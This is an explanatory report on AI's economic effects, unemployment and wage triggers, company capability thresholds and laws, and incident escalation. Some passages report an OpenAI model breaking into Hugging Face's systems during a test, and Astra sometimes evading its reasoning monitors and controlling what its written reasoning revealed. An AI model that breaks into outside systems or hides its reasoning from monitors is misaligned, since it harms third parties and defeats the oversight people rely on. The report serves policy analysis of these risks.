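Suppose an economy has eight units of capital per worker, where one unit can do as much work as one person. The table shows how output per worker and wages change as automation advances and the amount of capital stays the same. Both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 67% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 8.3 | 2.8 |
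| 89% or more | 9.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, because plentiful capital takes over work from scarce labour. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of each worker's time. Wages rise until machines can do two thirds of the tasks, then fall, although output keeps growing. Once machines can do 89 percent of the tasks, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

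More capital delays the fall. With 16 units per worker instead of eight, the wage at 80 percent automation would be 6.3 instead of 2.8. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain for people, wages keep growing in the long run as long as:

yearly decline in the share of tasks left to people < (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η

The right-hand side is the long-run growth rate of capital. It rises with productivity (A) and falls with people's impatience (ρ), the wear on machines (δ) and reluctance to postpone consumption (η). Korinek and Suh's values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or 18 percent a year. Capital grows much more slowly than that in every rich country today, so the condition is more useful than the 18 percent figure.

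Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In business as usual, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and wages grow by about 2 percent a year. In the next two, human abilities have an upper limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one scenario and five in the other. In both, wages collapse before automation is complete, regardless of how much people save. The collapse comes after about three years in the five-year scenario. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up with automation.

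A government would need a permanent new source of income for its citizens in the two AGI scenarios, but only temporary, though prolonged, income support in the fourth scenario. While wages were collapsing, it could not easily tell which of these scenarios it was in.

The results depend on what the model includes. If a tenth of income goes to something nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. The basic model also has no unemployment, because wages fall until everyone has work, so a trigger based on unemployment would never fire, even if wages collapsed.

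### From three scenarios to a model with unemployment

Korinek (2023) presented the first three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) magazine, and gave each a probability of more than 10 percent. He advised governments to watch AI test results, investment, adoption and labour statistics, and suggested introducing small basic incomes that they could increase when necessary. In his October 2024 slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, he shortened the fastest scenario from five years to between three and five.

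In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, published a new model that does include unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios cover the United States until 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robotics, so AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. People who lose these jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and many take a long time to find it.

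| Start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply results close to the substantial scenario.

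As in the older model, wages depend on investment. The average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI, because workers outside cognitive occupations earn much more. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage is instead 9.2 percent lower.

### What current figures can show

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as investment. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the economist Jason Furman attributed roughly 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related capital. Such a figure can overstate AI's contribution, because imported equipment adds to investment but not to American output.

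The productivity data are disputed. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. The Nightly puts growth that year at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjustments, including one for how intensively companies use their existing resources. In May, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) described faster work by individuals but no gain in the economy's overall efficiency.

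Small effects are what all three of the new scenarios imply for 2026. In the model, the productivity gain is approximately:

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks AI is used for × saving per task

For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the second factor at 14 percent and the third at 10 percent. Multiplied together, these imply that AI performs 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks. With a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 on their logarithmic scale, the gain is 0.25 to 0.4 percent, which is easy to miss in national statistics. Weak productivity figures for 2026 would therefore not rule out the extreme scenario.

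The share of tasks performed with AI would distinguish the scenarios sooner. The next table applies the growth curves in the model.

| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 7.5% | 30% |

Nearly all the divergence between the scenarios in GDP and employment comes after 2027, but a government that found AI performing more than 5 percent of tasks at the start of 2028 would know that AI was spreading faster than in the substantial scenario. It would need its own survey, because the current figure of 14 percent comes from the use of Anthropic's model Claude, and a government should not depend on an AI company to measure whether that company's products are replacing workers.

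### What the IMF asks governments to watch

The IMF held a workshop on AI with Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia on 10 and 11 December 2025. On the second day, six groups of IMF staff and outside experts worked through two scenarios, first assuming that policies stayed the same and then assuming that governments responded. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

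In both scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, but the speed of adoption differs. In baseline diffusion, regulation, public opposition and infrastructure shortages slow adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt that data centres will pay off. In runaway diffusion, AI spreads through the whole economy and some companies operate with no employees. Assuming the same technical progress in both scenarios let participants avoid arguing about it, but the exercise cannot help a government prepare for AI that improves slowly.

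Barhoumi and colleagues call AI a "macro-critical" transition, the IMF's term for an issue important enough to a country's economic stability to be covered in the Fund's regular reviews. They contrast it with a standard technology shock because AI could change, all at once, several things that policymakers rely on. Governments could lose income tax as employment falls. Central banks could find inflation harder to interpret, and unemployment would be a less reliable measure of the economy's spare capacity. Banks could suffer losses if dismissed workers stopped repaying loans or if companies had borrowed too much for data centres. Some of these problems could arrive years before the productivity gains.

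The note recommends that governments track AI adoption and use, investment, prices, the concentration of the industry and the exposure of different occupations, as close to real time as possible. It also recommends better data on how AI changes individual tasks and on how much financial institutions have invested in AI-sensitive industries. It sets no thresholds for these indicators, so a finance ministry that followed the advice could see adoption rising but would not know from the note at what level to change its budget.

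### Policies in stages

Some proposals assign policies to stages of the transition. In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, published by AI Frontiers in June, Cheng and Schaal (2026) argue that people who expect AI to be a normal technology and those who expect it to cause mass displacement may be describing different stages of the same process. For the near term, they recommend better labour data and payment systems, along with wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a worker has to take a lower-paid job. For the medium term, they propose taxes on consumption, profits or AI use, and subsidies for work such as caring for the elderly. In the long term, citizens would receive shares in AI companies, dividends from public wealth funds, or free basic services.

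Cheng and Schaal give no measurable condition for moving from one stage to the next. A government that follows their order could also start some policies too late. Cheng and Schaal cite economists who expect it to take decades to spread capital ownership widely, so a policy that people will need in the last stage may have to begin in the first.

Anthropic's own proposal comes closer to setting thresholds. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Anthropic recommends capital accounts and wage insurance now, and larger unemployment benefits once unemployment reaches recession levels. Payments similar to a universal basic income, and new kinds of taxes, would follow only if unemployment became unprecedented. Brookings describes Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. The company has an interest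 in where the last threshold is set, because AI developers might pay some of the new taxes. New taxes also take time to pass and collect, so a government that waited for unprecedented unemployment would start that process when it already needed the money.

### Testing an unemployment trigger

RAND called for emergency fiscal tools but did not specify what threshold should trigger them. One starting point is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019. Under her proposal, households would receive automatic payments when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. The rule's best-known false alarm came in August 2024, when it signalled an American recession that did not follow. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work.

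In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the rule would rightly not trigger, and in their extreme scenario it would trigger early. But it might miss the substantial scenario, in which unemployment rises by 0.8 points by 2030. If that rise were spread evenly over 2028 and 2029, unemployment would increase by 0.4 points a year and the rule would never trigger, even though cognitive employment would have fallen by almost 4 percent.

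Extended Benefits, an American programme that gives unemployed people additional weeks of support, has a different weakness. Under one trigger that states can adopt, the three-month average unemployment rate must be at least 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of one of the previous two years. If unemployment rose from 4 to 8 percent and stayed there, the extra benefits would end after about two years, because unemployment would no longer be rising. This rule suits a recession, after which jobs usually return, but would not suit lasting displacement by AI.

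Both rules also fail if AI reduces wages instead of jobs. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, wages for cognitive work were 42 percent lower than without AI, but overall unemployment was only 3.1 percent, below its normal level. With very rigid wages, unemployment reached 15.2 percent. The same technology could therefore set off every unemployment trigger or none, depending on how flexible wages are. A government needs a second trigger based on earnings, such as a 5 percent fall in real pay within a year in the most exposed occupations. Wage insurance would be the natural response. Cheng and Schaal cite an American scheme that raised participants' chances of employment by an estimated 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself.

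**Tying job losses to AI** is difficult. One method is to compare occupations. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent while employment in all other occupations grows by 4.6 percent, whereas an ordinary recession usually reduces employment in construction and manufacturing as well. But Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Employment would then be falling in almost every occupation, so the comparison would not reveal AI's effect when it was largest.

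It is probably better not to make income support depend on why someone lost their job. They have the same rent to pay whether their employer bought an AI system or lost a customer. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws on that programme's failures to argue that help for workers displaced by AI should be fast and match the scale of the disruption. Evidence about AI's role in job losses is more useful for deciding how long support should last and whether taxes need to change.

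Unemployment data also arrive late, which would delay income support. If unemployment in the extreme scenario rose evenly over 2028 and 2029, it would rise by about a third of a percentage point a month. The third month's figures would trigger the Sahm rule, but the government wouldn't publish them until the fourth month. If payments then took three months to arrive, unemployment would already be 2 points higher, equivalent to about 3.4 million more Americans without work.

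Preparing income support takes longer than paying it, so preparation needs an earlier trigger. Suppose benefit offices can cope with unemployment of up to 7 percent and need nine months to expand. If unemployment rises by a third of a percentage point a month, the trigger formula from flood planning gives 7 − (9 × ⅓), or 4 percent. That is barely above the normal 3.8 percent, so the trigger would fire constantly. The share of tasks performed with AI is a better signal for when to prepare. If it passed 5 percent by the start of 2028, officials could begin to hire staff, test payment systems and draft legislation. They could then use unemployment and earnings to decide when to pay.

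The type of support should determine how sensitive its trigger is. Raising unemployment benefits on a false alarm costs little, because few people claim them when few have lost their jobs. A payment to every household costs the same whether or not the alarm was false, so its trigger should require stronger evidence.

### Who pays

In the extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take about 9 percent of American GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older people. The economy's gain is almost three times the workers' loss, so it could in principle cover the compensation, but all of it goes to the owners of capital. Their income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income hardly changes.

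The gain could also be much smaller relative to the loss. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is as widespread as in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces workers, and capital grows slowly. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and compensation would use up 84 percent of the gain.

Governments would have to tax capital more as labour income became less important. Barhoumi and colleagues advise against blunt taxes on robots and prefer to tax economic rents, meaning profits beyond what is needed to attract the investment. They warn that higher corporate taxes may replace only part of the lost revenue, because companies can move and countries compete for them.

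The problem is worst for countries that buy AI services instead of producing them. A country that loses its call centres to AI also loses the income tax their staff paid, while the profits from the AI system are earned abroad. Robots could bring factories back to rich countries, and workshop participants expected migration to rich countries to decline, which would probably reduce the money that migrants send home.

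Indebted countries could face higher borrowing costs before they see any benefit from AI. If investors expect AI to make economies grow much faster, they may demand higher interest rates now. The return on capital in the extreme scenario is 1.8 percentage points higher than without AI. If borrowing costs rose by the same amount, a government with debt of 60 percent of GDP would eventually pay about 1.1 percent of GDP more in interest each year. At the time of the workshop, interest rates showed little sign that investors expected such growth soon.

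An automatic trigger does not help a government that has no money to release. International lenders could offer it a loan, but that would add to its debt just as its tax revenue was shrinking. An international fund could instead pay grants when employment or tax revenue falls below an agreed level, similar to insurance schemes that pay governments after a drought. The countries that earn the most from AI would have to finance the fund, and they would have no obvious reason to agree once they knew how large the payments would be.

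### The dispute over automatic triggers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, unions and civil society groups, held a workshop with the Windfall Trust in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. According to the Partnership's report, *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 participants considered which actions started in 2026 would be useful in both of two scenarios for 2030. In the Slow future, people work fewer hours than they want and their earnings become less stable. In the Fast future, jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. The scenarios drew partly on the OECD's trajectories.

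Some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance or other support. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Participants in the American discussions also favoured expanding Medicare and Social Security to provide services that do not depend on having a job, because the Fast future might leave no time to set up new programmes.

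Separate discussions about the rest of the world produced different priorities. Participants in these discussions were especially wary of loans for countries that already have heavy debts. They saw training mainly as a response to the Slow future and preferred public investment and social protection in the Fast one, whereas the Americans generally wanted training in both. The more popular proposals for the rest of the world included open-source models trained on local data and international data on how AI affects work, which could help countries gain from AI but would not provide unemployment benefits.

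Many participants doubted that their proposals were large enough for the Fast future. The workshop is a useful record of what unions and AI companies might both accept, but it adds less independent evidence than its different membership suggests. The Windfall Trust also helped the IMF design its scenarios. Economists from Anthropic and OpenAI sit on the Partnership on AI committee that guides the project, and Anthropic's, Peter McCrory, co-wrote the new economic model.

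American history supports both sides of the argument about triggers. Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970, during a recession, which fits the sceptics' view that such policies follow crises. It also passed emergency benefits in 2008 and 2020, so the permanent trigger did not settle in advance how much help people would get. But the programme has remained in law for more than fifty years, so legislators have not had to recreate it in each recession. If a legislature will not pass a trigger for AI now, supporters of the trigger can draft the law, choose the statistics and test the payment system, so that a bill is ready when the next recession makes legislators willing to vote for it.

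## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

Legislatures have rarely passed automatic triggers for AI policy, but several AI companies have written their own, called if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests behind these commitments to tripwires. The first proponents of such commitments had nation states in mind, but companies adopted them sooner. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term "if-then commitment" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, later led the most important rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

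### From a path to harm to a threshold

A company sets a capability threshold by starting with a harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI then looks for plausible ways AI could lead to such a harm. It sets thresholds only for those that it can measure, that were not possible with the tools of 2021, and whose effects would be immediate or irreversible. Political persuasion does not meet these criteria, so OpenAI handles it under other policies.

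The next task is to find the step where AI would make the most difference. Suppose an attack requires four steps, and an untrained person's chances of completing them are 80, 50, 5 and 50 percent. The chance of completing all four is 1 percent. If an AI system makes the first step certain, the overall chance rises only to 1.25 percent, but if it raises the chance of completing the third step from 5 to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 10 percent. A useful test therefore measures help with the third step, even if the model is better at the first.

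A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest a model has crossed the threshold. It can then commission slower studies, such as trials with experts or laboratory work by outside groups. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

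Someone has to choose how much harm is acceptable, as with the Maeslant barrier. California's AI law sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI does. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic's early policy also included a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) was still a factor of six below the threshold. At a growth rate of nine times a year, which Anthropic uses as an example, that margin would last about ten months, or five if progress were twice as fast. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support that much precision.

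### Three company frameworks

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table compares the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework with OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Help with chemical and biological weapons, potential for sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, signs of misalignment |
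| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a separate trust | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Protections that Anthropic lists for itself, public risk reports, and delay in two situations | Security suited to the level, and a written argument that release is safe |

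The same model can cross a threshold at one company and none at another. OpenAI, for example, put its Astra model in the company's highest category because of the model's skill at cyberattack. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so Astra would not have crossed a threshold there on the basis of that skill alone.

All three companies judge their own models. OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue for the claim in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That is a fair reading of the document, though OpenAI did take costly measures when Astra approached the Critical threshold.

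### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, commits the company to delay development or release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. A common account of the policy, that Anthropic will slow down only if its rivals take safety measures it can verify, is partly right.

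In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays as needed, regardless of competitors' safety measures, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic then delays until it at least matches their protections. The policy's standard is strong evidence and a best effort to assess competitors, which is weaker than verification.

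Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival whose safety measures are poor or unknown. That is probably the most dangerous case, and it resembles the race in AI 2027, where a Chinese project is two months behind. Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it is still free to slow down in such a race, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. Earlier versions of its policy promised more, though a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore think the old pause commitment was weaker than it looked, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. A critic in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the old text read as unconditional, and calls the change "massive".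 Both views can be right, since readers who relied on the main text had reason to expect a pause.

Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Any threshold with burdensome consequences has this problem. The timing of the rewrite illustrates the concern. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a threshold does not firmly bind a company that can move it as its models approach it.

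### Anthropic's research threshold

The new threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. A doubled pace means two years of normal progress in one year. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

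Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met this threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

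Counting expected progress makes the threshold more like a flood planner's trigger, because Anthropic can act before test results show the full acceleration. The company has reason to want this, since it admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR had access to the full version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR and Anthropic could at least argue about measured progress, but for the November decision, the public does not know which future models Anthropic had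 in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports. It does not require a pause, but on 30 November the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

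If each model normally takes ten weeks to help build its successor, a 14-day wait makes each generation take 20 percent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it take more than twice as long. The nine-month wait proposed by the AI Futures Project would slow progress far more than either.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response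 to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI had some warning, because it had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework 11 days later. Either six months was not enough time to finish the rules for the Critical level, or OpenAI had not used the time to do so.

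OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet a new set of security controls and continued the rest. It announced those controls together with the finding. This satisfied the framework if the controls count as a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

An incident in July also contributed to the slowdown. During a test, a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, while it raised its security requirements. Because the incident and the threshold both contributed to the delays, it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done in response to the threshold alone.

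OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the company's first warning.

As a safeguard, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop suspicious work. According to Constantin, the internal version of this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed.

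OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports weaknesses in this protection. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors. It was less likely to break security rules in ordinary tests, but OpenAI later added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

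In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that its results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The finding is valuable because the institute does not sell the models. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the finding supports OpenAI's judgement of what the models can do but does not show whether the safeguards are sufficient.

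OpenAI has since made its process stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The threshold had at least forced the company to look for a dangerous capability, disclose it and delay some work, although it had to write many of the detailed rules after the model had reached the threshold.

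### Computing power and revenue in law

Legislators have mostly chosen thresholds that are easier to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

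California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its computing limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. All developers above that limit have some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Illinois has passed a similar law, which will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

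For an ordinary language model, a company can estimate the computing power in advance with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit. A regulator can check a company's operation count against its chips and electricity use, and its revenue against audited accounts.

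These measures become less accurate indicators of risk over time because developers can get more capability from the same computing power every year. The OECD's trajectories paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that rate still held after the AI Act came into force in August 2024, the computing power needed halved three and a half times by December 2026. A developer could then match a model that had needed 10^25 operations with about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the Act's limit.

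The limit can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed 10^25 operations with models that are no longer unusual, and regulators may spend their time on harmless ones. A lower limit would cover models trained more efficiently but make this problem worse. Counting training operations also leaves out some sources of capability, such as letting a finished model reason for longer or giving it better tools.

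Revenue is an even less direct measure of risk. A revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork they cannot afford, but a new company with rich investors and few customers could build a very capable model while its revenue was still below $500 million. A developer that gives its model away might never reach that figure.

The legal thresholds make sense for deciding whom to regulate. California uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies must follow what they publish, which gives voluntary promises legal force but also gives companies a reason to promise little or use vague terms. A legislature could reduce that incentive by setting minimum capability thresholds itself, though it would need to update them as tests changed.

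The division of labour has some support among specialists. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and also held a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set thresholds together, and that there should be different types of threshold, each with a specific purpose. They were divided over the role of computing power, how to set each type of threshold and how many there should be. The survey supports using more than one measure, but it doesn't show whether a legislature should set a computing power threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. It ran from August to October 2024, before any company had announced that a model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold.

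OpenAI has proposed a measure somewhere between computing power and a test of dangerous skills. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)

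A model that is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words has a surprise of three bits and a perplexity of eight. Better models have lower perplexity. A limit based on perplexity would become outdated more slowly than one based on a count of training operations, because perplexity, unlike the count, falls when developers find better methods.

But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also doesn't show what a model can do with its knowledge. AI 2040's proposed pause at the level of top human experts would still need direct tests of expert work.

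### Tripwires under competition

The best argument for capability thresholds, which also underlies Buterin's proposed bargain, is that people who disagree about the future can still accept the same rule. A company that sets a threshold also decides what to do before it has a finished model and customers waiting. A threshold works less well if the company leaves most of the response for later, as OpenAI does with its Critical level.

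The most practical objection is that it is hard to verify whether a threshold has been crossed. A company knows its models best but has an interest in the result, while an outside tester may see only part of the evidence. The remedy is for one organisation to build the model and another to decide whether it has crossed the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would combine testing and audits with evaluators embedded inside AI companies. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. But access alone would not have settled the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold, because METR had the full report and still could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. The evaluators would also need authority to decide doubtful cases, and a rule for what happens while they are undecided.

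Competition is harder to deal with, because obeying even a perfectly measured threshold costs money. Mengesha and colleagues warn that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint unless states can verify and enforce it. OpenAI could hold Astra back for a few weeks and remain among the leading companies, but waiting a year for better alignment methods would be much harder if a rival were four months behind. Voluntary thresholds are therefore more credible when companies can build the required safeguards quickly than when the safeguards do not yet exist.

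Both companies now want rules that apply to their competitors. Amodei proposes limiting how fast AI improves itself, but he rejects a complete halt because he fears authoritarian states would take the lead. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind, but does not say who would enforce them. Established companies may also benefit from rules that new companies struggle to meet, which is a reason to apply the strictest duties only to the most capable models.

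A national law would solve only part of the problem, because companies abroad could continue. But it would remove the pressure from domestic rivals and give a government something definite to offer in negotiations with other countries. For that, the government would need its own way to confirm that a model had crossed a threshold, and a plan for what to do next.

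## Escalating an AI incident and the state capabilities it requires

A government may be unable to handle a serious AI incident alone, because the developer, the computers running the system and the people it harms can be in three different countries. Two teams at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, worked on this problem in 2026. The first wrote criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Schwab, Gomez and colleagues) summarises the criteria, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method. The second team, Mengesha and colleagues, warns that disputes over thresholds can block action, and asks what a state should be able to do in many different crises.

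### Eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues drew their criteria from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the reporting rules of other fields, including nuclear safety, aviation and banking. An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: escalation, which mobilises several governments; an alert, which shares information or offers help; or no international action.

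| Criterion | Question | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Continue |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules cover this use of AI? | Continue |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model, or can its developer no longer be sure of controlling a system? | Escalate |
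| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
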